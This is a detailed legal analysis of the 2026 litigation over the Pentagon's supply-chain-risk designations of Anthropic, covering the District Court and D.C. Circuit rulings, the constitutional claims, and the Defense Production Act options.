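| To what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function or the information on it |
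| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus the kinds of procurement action the agency may take |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| How far exclusion reaches | Supplies for national security systems, including through subcontracts | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
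| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under Section 3252, the adversary can be someone other than the supplier. If a foreign spy service tampered with an honest company's product, for example, the Pentagon could exclude the product. But Michael's complaints concerned Anthropic's own conduct, so the Pentagon had to treat an American company with a Top Secret clearance as an adversary of the United States. Section 4713 avoids this difficulty because its phrase "any person" includes a friendly American company.

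The two lists of conduct are almost the same, except that their last verbs are "subvert" and "manipulate". To subvert a system is to undermine it, but to manipulate a product can mean either to interfere with it dishonestly or simply to handle it with skill. The appeal depended largely on this ambiguity.

Section 3252 covers systems for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. The District Court found nothing in it that lets the Pentagon keep a company out of other agencies, or make every defence contractor stop working with that company. The regulations also exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. A shipbuilder's marketing department could therefore keep using Claude even if the Pentagon had barred the model from the ship's combat system.

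Under both statutes, officials must consider milder measures before they exclude a supplier. For example, the Pentagon could have let the contract end, or barred Claude from weapons systems while keeping it for office work. Under Section 3252, the secretary must also tell congressional committees which milder measures the Pentagon considered and why they were inadequate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, which supported Anthropic, argued that the 2018 act likewise puts mitigation ahead of outright bans.

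### The case in the Michael memo

Michael's March 2 memo contains nearly all of the government's reasoning. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, while still negotiating with Anthropic himself.

He wrote that the operational veto he saw in Anthropic's terms "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk" in Section 3252. On that theory, Anthropic met the definition by insisting on its terms, even if it never tampered with anything.

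The rest of the memo covers both technology and Anthropic's behaviour. Besides warning of a shutdown or a hidden change, Michael wrote that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He then described how a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an "unacceptable national security threat". By his account, the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, when it asked for a role in approving operations, and when it used the talks for "public relations" and became hostile in the press. The risk finally became unacceptable, he wrote, when the Anthropic executive asked about the use of Claude in the Maduro raid. In words quoted by Bot Mutiny, that question "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make Claude stop working.

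The government later dropped the memo's warning about a shutdown. The memo's other complaints describe a supplier that bargained hard and argued its case in public. Michael needed some evidence that such a supplier would go on to sabotage its product, and he offered his loss of trust.

He also did not discuss any milder measure. The Pentagon's file contained one earlier document, a vendor's "Due Diligence Preliminary Report" dated February 26, but the District Court found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described. Hegseth had already threatened Anthropic with the designation by that date.

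### Judge Lin's judgment of August 27

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, and in August gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the company did not meet the definition in Section 3252. She read the section as covering "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms", and Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon which uses it would not allow.

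The government's lawyers argued that the designation was a prediction and that judges should defer to the Pentagon's expertise in such predictions. They said Anthropic's public hostility suggested that it might secretly poison a model if it could not get its way. Lin accepted that judges owed the Pentagon deference but found no "articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms", even if the Pentagon then trusts it less. Otherwise the secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult, and the statutory definition would no longer limit him.

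Joel Thayer of AFPI replied the next day that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an important AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander does need to know whether a tool will work, and doubt about that is a good reason to buy a different one. But Congress limited Section 3252 to the narrower danger posed by adversaries, and an unreliable supplier is not necessarily an adversary.

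#### The ban on unrelated business

Hegseth's post of February 27 banned contractors from commercial dealings with Anthropic, a broader restriction than even a valid designation would impose. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a supermarket chain that sells food to an Army base from using Claude in its customer service.

The government conceded that no statute authorised this order and did not defend it. Its lawyers instead asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no power to order it. She refused. Hegseth had never withdrawn the order, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyer would not agree to a ruling that blocked it. The Pentagon also has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the ban quietly by giving no new work to companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already told clients that it might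 be best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

#### Missing steps and doubtful reasons

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had examined them. His six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the discussion that Section 3252 requires. Under the Pentagon's own regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it. He explained that his office had taken over such work for AI after reorganisations in 2025, but the regulations had not changed. Michael was also bargaining with the supplier, which shows why a separate official should assess the risk.

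Lin cited a rule that restricts subcontracts over $45,000 with debarred companies as an example of a milder measure. This was not her best example, because the rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude, and applies only once the government has started or completed some form of exclusion. Her broader argument is stronger, because the Pentagon could have used its normal purchasing powers to remove Claude from its national security systems, and Anthropic was willing to help.

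Finally, Lin held that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". A court can set aside an agency's decision on this ground if the explanation contradicts the evidence or hides the real reason. The government cited a Supreme Court ruling that officials may favour an outcome before they study it. But in that case the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision. The Pentagon finished two business days after Hegseth's post, and changed its explanation during the lawsuit. Lin also thought a real fear of sabotage was hard to reconcile with Michael's continuing talks with Anthropic, or with the government's interest in the company's new Mythos model. She concluded that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic in retaliation for its speech.

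The government asked Lin to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its mistakes. She refused, because correcting the paperwork could not bring Anthropic's conduct within the definition. She set aside both the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. She also ruled, on constitutional grounds, against the Treasury, the State Department and six other agencies that had ordered their staff to stop using Claude. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and under her ruling agencies could still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic.

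### What the appeals court made of "manipulate"

Anthropic's challenge under Section 4713 went badly from the start. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

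On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, read the key words in their plainest dictionary senses. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that "manipulate" meant "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" meant "to decline to grant or allow". On Katsas's reading, Anthropic manipulates the design of its product to deny the customer a function when it trains Claude to refuse some tasks.

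Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A law on sabotage and stolen data could therefore apply to a company that everyone agrees is not a foreign agent.

#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought that the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Here those words include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson concluded that "manipulate" also requires "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also thought the legislative history showed that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind, and wrote that it did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"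 that the government dislikes.

In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, she also said that under the ruling, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The wording partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but did not repeat it before "manipulate", and it wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". Both choices favour Katsas's reading. But "or otherwise manipulate" implies that sabotage is a way of manipulating a product, and few people would describe sabotage as skilful arrangement. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the threat supported the opposite reading.

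The majority's reading also covers much ordinary software. Making a program stop working when its licence runs out counts as designing it to deny use. So does training an AI model to refuse requests for help with nerve gas. If nearly every AI supplier meets the definition, the Pentagon cannot use it to identify the dangerous ones. Any real limit on the secretary then has to come from the other requirements, such as the search for milder measures.

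Those requirements did not help Anthropic much. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining "every possible use of Claude" by every main contractor. That argument is practical, because a large military cannot study each piece of software for months. But a secretary could make it about any supplier, since a total ban is nearly always quicker than a partial one. The requirement to consider milder measures has little effect if the work of considering them is enough reason to reject them.

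The definition also fits the dispute awkwardly. The red lines were terms in a contract, and a contract term alone does not change how a product works. The majority therefore had to rely on Anthropic's training of Claude, including what the company might put into later versions. Henderson objected that the majority treated a contractor able and willing to enforce its terms as "not only a risk but a certainty".

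#### The notice that came afterwards

Section 4713 normally gives a supplier the chance to respond before the agency decides. Hegseth skipped this step, citing urgency. Anthropic learned of the exclusion on March 4 but did not receive the determination until March 19, according to its brief. By then it had already sued. The company sent the Pentagon a response, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to change his decision.

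The D.C. Circuit held that any mistake about urgency was harmless, because Anthropic had by then "already mounted a failed challenge" and could not show that an earlier one would have gone better. This reasoning assumes that Hegseth was as open to persuasion in June as he would have been before March 3. He had told the public on February 27 that "this decision is final", and reversing it would have been embarrassing. An earlier exchange might at least have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. The claim of urgency was also doubtful because, as Anthropic pointed out in its D.C. Circuit case, the Pentagon barred contractors from using Claude but wanted the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

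### Why both rulings can stand

Each court ruled on a different exclusion. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear Section 4713 cases, so Lin had no power to decide whether Anthropic met that section's broader definition, and she did not try. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. A company that is not an adversary who might subvert a system can still be a person who manipulates a product, at least in Katsas's sense of the word.

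The wording does not explain every difference between the rulings, however. Both statutes require a finding about less intrusive measures, and both courts had much the same evidence. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had only pretended to consider such measures, while Katsas accepted the secretary's preference for a clean break. Lin also found that the stated reasons were a pretext for retaliation, whereas the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion and attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The judges disagreed about how closely courts should examine a claim of national security, and another court could not resolve that disagreement by comparing the two definitions.

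Anthropic's victory in California changed little for the Pentagon's own purchases, because the other designation keeps Claude out. It mattered more for Anthropic's other business, because it removed the eight civilian agencies' orders and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company.

In its October 13 petition, Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit, rather than a three-judge panel, to rehear the case. It argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also says the ruling puts other American businesses at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

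The petition was still undecided on November 20. Morse predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed earlier rulings in favour of the executive. If the court takes the case, it will ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation will stay in force unless the judges suspend it. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's temporary order of March, and the appeals court put that case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED expects years of appeals over both designations.

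### What contractors can still do with Claude

From February 27 to March 26, Hegseth's post, taken literally, required defence contractors to cut every tie with Anthropic. The formal designation was narrower in law, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told its clients that it covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to write the prohibition "into all current and future contracts" with defence companies.

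Since Lin's judgment, a contractor may again buy Claude for business that has nothing to do with the military. It may not use Anthropic's models on its defence contracts, because the Section 4713 designation still applies. For example, a company that makes navigation equipment for the Pentagon and a phone app for hikers can build Claude into the app but not into the equipment.

Many uses are harder to classify. The company's engineers might ask Claude to find errors in code that both products share, or its lawyers might use Claude to summarise a Pentagon contract. In either case, Claude would have helped with the Pentagon's work without being part of the delivered equipment. Section 3252's exemption for incidental equipment might have settled some of these cases, but a contractor cannot safely assume that it also applies under Section 4713. Katsas's approval of a "clean break" also suggests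 that the court would not expect the Pentagon to sort through such uses one by one.

A cautious company may therefore give up Claude altogether. After the September ruling, Blank Rome lawyers advised contractors to assess whether to do so, in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If enough contractors drop Claude, even without an official order, Anthropic will lose much of the unrelated business that Lin's judgment was meant to protect. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed in April, had already argued that the Pentagon was in effect debarring Anthropic without the required procedure.

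Anthropic's losses from this are hard to estimate. The company told the District Court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her order had been protecting the company since March. Anthropic's estimate assumed that the ban on contractors' other dealings would survive, so the loss from the remaining designation should be smaller.

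CCIA warned that the ruling treats open, ordinary licence conditions as a possible security risk and makes it harder for commercial firms to work with the military. Other software suppliers can make their own exclusion less likely by accepting every lawful use at the start. A supplier that keeps a restriction now risks having the Pentagon exclude its product from other companies' defence work too, even if it has stated the restriction openly and has never interfered with a customer's system.

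## Constitutional limits on punishing a refusal

Even when a statute lets an agency exclude a supplier, the Constitution may forbid the agency's reason or procedure. In each of its lawsuits, Anthropic argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by harming it without first hearing its side. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted both claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit rejected both on September 25.

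### The government as buyer and as sovereign

Andrew McCarthy wrote in National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* that the government could properly decide to drop Claude, but that it was "grossly improper" to punish Anthropic with a security designation for resisting and objecting in public.

When the government officially labels Anthropic a danger to the country, or tells other companies not to trade with a supplier, it acts as a sovereign, using powers that no private customer has when it drops Claude.

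The First Amendment limits the government both when it regulates and when it employs or buys, but courts allow it more room as an employer or a buyer. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for criticising it in a newspaper. The Supreme Court weighed the teacher's interest in speaking against the board's interest in running its services well. It later extended this approach to independent contractors, in a case about a rubbish haulier who had criticised a county board. The government therefore can't freely drop a contractor for its opinions, though it may win in court if the speech does enough damage to the work.

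Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that a company refusing to be complicit in something is not necessarily speaking, so punishing the refusal does not by itself violate the First Amendment. For a First Amendment claim, Anthropic therefore needed evidence that the government was reacting to what the company had said, not just to its refusal of a contract term.

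### The test for retaliation

Anthropic had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If Anthropic proved all three, the government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without that motive. Showing that it could have found a lawful reason was not enough.

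The government argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin disagreed, relying partly on a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that a union's bargaining with the government can involve speech of great public concern. Anthropic had explained its red lines privately to the Pentagon and publicly, and she treated both explanations as protected speech. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage others. In a brief to the court, 38 people who work in AI said the measures were already discouraging professional debate about the technology's risks.

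### The evidence of motive

Most of the argument was about the third requirement. In their posts of February 27, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Both men said it had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. She also thought that announcing the punishment on social media, before anyone had issued the formal findings, made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

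Her reading of "strong-arm" is open to doubt. Trump complained that Anthropic had tried to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service", which sounds more like an objection to the contract. The insults are harder to explain that way, and Dorf on Law called them "essentially admissions" that Anthropic's views were part of what annoyed the administration.

The Michael memo is stronger evidence because it gives the official reasons for the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW", cited public statements by Amodei and others as grounds for distrust, and said the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A buyer may reasonably want a supplier to keep negotiations confidential, but a supplier can criticise a policy publicly without disclosing them, and Michael counted the criticism itself against Anthropic.

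The government also relied on a message that Amodei sent to his staff on February 27, which The Information later published. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said that Trump's officials disfavoured Anthropic partly because it supported AI regulation. Lin noted that the government's own index dated the article March 4, the day after Hegseth's formal decision, and nothing suggested that officials had known of the message earlier. It was also odd for the government to cite the message while denying that it had acted because of Anthropic's speech.

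#### Whether the government would have acted anyway

The government mainly argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term privately. Lin found no support for this in their earlier relationship. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for about two years without any sign of distrust. In the one negotiating email the government cited about "trust", Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the press.

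Hegseth's January 9 order could also explain the timing. It made the lawful-use term compulsory, so restrictions the Pentagon had once tolerated now broke its policy. News coverage of the dispute grew in the same weeks, so it is hard to tell whether the order or the coverage changed officials' minds.

Lin also cited the government's statement in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, she reasoned, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms. This was one of her weaker arguments, because Hegseth had offered Anthropic that option on February 24, months before the government's lawyers wrote those words.

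#### The March 4 email and the Mythos talks

The government argued that officials who wanted to punish Anthropic for its speech would have stopped negotiating after its public statements. Michael was still negotiating on March 4, when he thanked Amodei for sending a draft quickly, wrote that the two sides were "very close", and appears to have attached new wording. He added that he hoped it would work, "as I am running out of time". Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic in public for its criticism while remaining willing to make a quiet deal with it afterwards.

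The email weakens the claim that Michael feared sabotage, but it is less useful for judging whether speech was the motive. An official who only wanted the lawful-use term would also have kept negotiating, and might have used the designation as leverage.

The April talks about Mythos raised similar doubts. Anthropic had offered the model for defensive cybersecurity work and briefed senior officials from several agencies. The government gave the court no evidence of why it would hold such talks with a company it considered an intolerable risk. But the talks came weeks after the designation and concerned a new product, and the White House may have changed its mind once it saw what Mythos could do. The talks are better evidence that a government-wide ban was unnecessary than of what Hegseth was thinking in early March.

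### Why the rules for contractors' speech did not save the ban

Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply, because the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors went far beyond ending a contract. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* covers only maintaining or ending a contract. Lin added that making a public example of a company is meant to deter others, and that a government regulating other companies' behaviour acts as a sovereign.

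She then applied *Pickering* anyway, in case she was wrong. Anthropic passed the first part of the test because it had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI, a matter of public concern, rather than a private grievance about one contract. The government then had to show that its interests outweighed Anthropic's right to speak. National security is among the weightiest interests a government can have, but the measures did not match the danger. The president's order covered even the National Endowment for the Arts, which has no combat operations that a sabotaged model could disrupt. Hegseth had also threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security a few days before he called Anthropic a threat.

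The government could point to a recent appeals court victory in a case where a federal employees' union had challenged an executive order as retaliation. The court found that some hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points did not make the order retaliatory. Lin distinguished that case because the order itself contained no hostile language and had a legitimate basis in national security, whereas the measures against Anthropic were full of hostile language.

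At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether the First Amendment forbids ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Lin thought it plainly does.

Lin's argument that the measures reached too far is strongest against the two posts. The formal designation covered only national security systems, and on its own it looks more like a purchasing decision. But Lin judged the measures together, as the government had agreed she should, so the breadth of the posts counted against the designation too.

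### The appeals court's answer on motive

The D.C. Circuit used a similar test. According to Reason, which quotes the opinion, Judge Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on the safe use of AI and that the exclusion was a serious enough penalty. But he could "discern no causal connection between the two", and concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

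Katsas relied mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet in 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon took no action against it and signed a large agreement with it. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, and acted only when he had finally refused the term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official action is lawful. He also read Hegseth's post as mostly about the contract, since it described "how not *to do business*" with the Pentagon.

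All three judges had taken a similar view of the cause in April, when they described the refusal as the "impetus" for the determination in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted. Judge Henderson did not return to the question in her September dissent, because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion anyway.

The timeline is good evidence against the claim that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its general views on AI safety. It is much weaker evidence against Lin's finding, which was about Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) says Anthropic claimed it was punished both for expressing its position in public and for sticking to it. Amodei did both in his statement of February 26, so the government's response the next day is consistent with either motive.

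The memo separates the refusal from the speech more clearly than the timeline does, because Michael listed the contract terms and the hostility in the press as separate sources of risk. In the passage that Reason quotes, Katsas discusses Hegseth's post but not this part of the memo. The refusal was probably necessary for the exclusion, since Hegseth had promised not to designate Anthropic if it agreed. But given the memo, it is hard to accept that speech played no part.

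### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment protects people and companies from losing liberty or property without a fair procedure. A company usually can't claim this protection for damage to its reputation alone. It must also have lost something it had a legal right to, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court held that Wisconsin had to give people a hearing before officials could post their names as excessive drinkers and bar anyone from selling them alcohol. Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both kinds of harm, because the government had labelled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

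The judge thought the government should have warned Anthropic before acting, shown it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply at least in writing. She took this rule largely from D.C. Circuit cases about organisations the government had labelled security risks. One of them, decided nine days before her judgment, concerned Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the government's action only after it had sued, too late to correct the Pentagon's mistake about remote access.

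Lin accepted that real urgency can excuse a lack of warning. For example, a suspected terrorist group might move its money if warned that the government was about to freeze it. She saw no comparable danger from Anthropic, because the Pentagon could have held off installing any new version of Claude while it considered Anthropic's reply. Secrecy did not explain the lack of warning either, since the government later put its whole file on the court's public docket. Hegseth had also given Anthropic three days' notice of the threat, which would have made little sense if he suspected the company of sabotage.

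In September the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had met the constitutional standard because it promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to contest them. In April the court's judges had listed the meaning of urgency among the case's "novel and difficult questions", as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. After Hegseth reaffirmed the designation in June, Anthropic filed a second, "protective" petition against that decision, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

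A later hearing can correct some mistakes, such as a wrongly withheld payment. But the Pentagon's reconsideration came three months after Anthropic received notice, and it could not undo the effect the label had already had on customers. Lin therefore required a "strong justification" for acting before a hearing, and found none. Her argument was the stronger one, because the Pentagon could have protected itself for a few weeks by declining updates.

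### Law, facts or different actions

The courts disagree partly because they reviewed different actions. The two posts before Lin offered Anthropic no procedure and reached well beyond military purchasing. The Section 4713 exclusion before the D.C. Circuit was narrower and gave Anthropic a way to respond. A judge could reasonably find the posts unconstitutional and uphold the exclusion.

That explains only part of the difference. Hegseth made both designations on March 3, on much the same evidence, but the two courts disagreed about why he did it. On retaliation, they disagreed mainly about the facts. Both accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the government couldn't punish it. Lin found that speech was a substantial motive and required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. Katsas found no causal link, so the government had nothing further to prove.

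The courts disagreed more about the law on due process, specifically about when a hearing after the event is good enough. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the appeals court's decision conflicts with that court's earlier cases and with Lin's ruling, Bot Mutiny reported.

### Refusing in private and in public

Both rulings treat public advocacy about the safe use of AI as protected speech, but neither gives a developer a right to a contract on its own terms.

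A company is not necessarily safer if it refuses quietly. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion because of the refusal itself, so under its ruling a company could face a designation even if it said nothing to the press. Under Lin's ruling, the reasons a company gives in private also count as protected speech, but the company would need evidence that officials punished it for them, and confidential talks will seldom produce evidence as useful to a court as Hegseth's post.

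Refusing in public creates more evidence and may provoke the punishment. If Lin was right about the motive, Anthropic would probably have fared better by keeping quiet, and the First Amendment is supposed to prevent that pressure to stay silent. A company that speaks out can improve its position by stating its general views well before a negotiation fails, keeping private talks courteous, and offering to help the customer leave. Lin used Anthropic's polite emails and its offer of a smooth transition as evidence that the government was angry about something other than the bargaining.

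Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticised officials for making flimsy security allegations and attacking companies on social media. Officials could learn from this to avoid public attacks and cite only the rejected term, which would make their decisions much harder to challenge even if their real motive were the same. They could also rely on Section 4713 alone, which would send the company's challenge to the D.C. Circuit.

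## Forcing a company to supply its model

The Pentagon also considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude rather than excluding the company. When Hegseth threatened on February 24 to designate Anthropic, he raised the Defense Production Act as the alternative. Congress passed that law in 1950 so that the president could direct American industry during the Korean War.

Accounts of the threat differ on what Anthropic would have had to do. In the account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted, Hegseth wanted the company's services without its restrictions. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026), citing Axios, described a threat to make Anthropic "tailor its model to the military's needs", which might have meant training a new version. The government would have a much stronger legal case for the first demand than the second.

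### How the act works

The act covers anything that serves "national defense". The definition, which the Mercatus Center quotes, includes military production, homeland security and "any directly related activity", so an order for Claude would almost certainly qualify.

Hegseth probably had in mind the powers in Title I, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president can make a company accept a defence contract and perform it before its other work. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The Pentagon can place priority orders itself, but the Commerce Department holds most of the power to allocate.

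The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) gives a company 10 or 15 working days to answer a priority order, known as a rated order, depending on the order's grade, and as little as six hours in some emergencies. The company can't charge the government more than a comparable customer or impose different terms. It may refuse if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", if the order is for something it doesn't supply, or if the order is for a product that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The Commerce Department can override all of these protections.

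A company has fewer grounds to refuse an allocation order. The eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires it to comply with every such order unless the rules specifically provide otherwise. Officials used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. The regulations treat it as a last resort, for when priority orders can't secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the economy. The Pentagon had no shortage of Claude and objected to Anthropic's terms.

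The government can ask a court to enforce an order, and a person who wilfully disobeys one faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term would worry its executives.

A company that obeys an order to supply its model gets some protection from lawsuits. If Anthropic delayed a hospital's work to serve the Pentagon, the hospital could not win damages for the delay, even if a court later found the order invalid. But this protection does not entitle the company to reimbursement from the government. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam, for settling veterans' claims, although some had been compelled to make the herbicide.

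#### Whether the act is in force

The act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended it to December 11 in a stopgap spending law, whose text is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The president signed the law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The act is therefore in force, but the president will lose the power to issue new Title I orders on December 11 unless Congress extends it again.

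The Defense Production Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Its protection from lawsuits is one of the few provisions that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), so a company that had obeyed an order before a lapse would keep that protection.

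A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to 2031 and limit Title I orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The new limit might not help an AI company much, because the president declares national emergencies himself and dozens are usually in effect at once.

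### Supplying the existing model first

The easiest order to defend would put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers. If computing capacity were short, Anthropic would have to serve the military before a bank. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls this power "well established" and says the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, tells contractors they must accept a rated (priority) order for anything they normally sell, if they can meet the delivery terms.

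This would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. The Pentagon was not waiting behind other customers for Claude, and Anthropic could have argued that its long-standing usage policy was one of its regular terms of sale.

But a priority order could have helped with the Pentagon's other fear, that a supplier might stop supplying it in the middle of a war. If Anthropic had tried to stop supplying Claude Gov to the Pentagon while still selling it to other agencies, the government could probably have ordered it to continue on the usual terms. The government would have less success ordering Anthropic to supply a model it had trained for its own research and never sold, since the regulations by default let a company refuse orders for products it doesn't sell.

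### Supplying it without the usage policy

An order to supply Claude without the red lines would be a much closer case. The government could argue that the usage policy is not part of the product, because the model's weights and abilities stay the same when the policy changes. The District Court's description of the policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit" helps this argument.

Anthropic could reply that it sells a service with conditions attached, and that nobody can buy Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. On this view, the government would be ordering a service Anthropic doesn't offer, which the regulations normally let a company refuse to provide.

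The government could avoid that dispute by using allocation instead, because the statute lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this wording gives the government a slightly stronger case. Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analysed how the act applies to AI, told him that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

There are good reasons to doubt the allocation argument, though. Allocating something usually means deciding who gets how much of it, as officials did with copper. If the power to set conditions also let the president delete any contract term he disliked, he could rewrite every defence supplier's licence without going to Congress. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so judges have had few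 chances to settle its limits.

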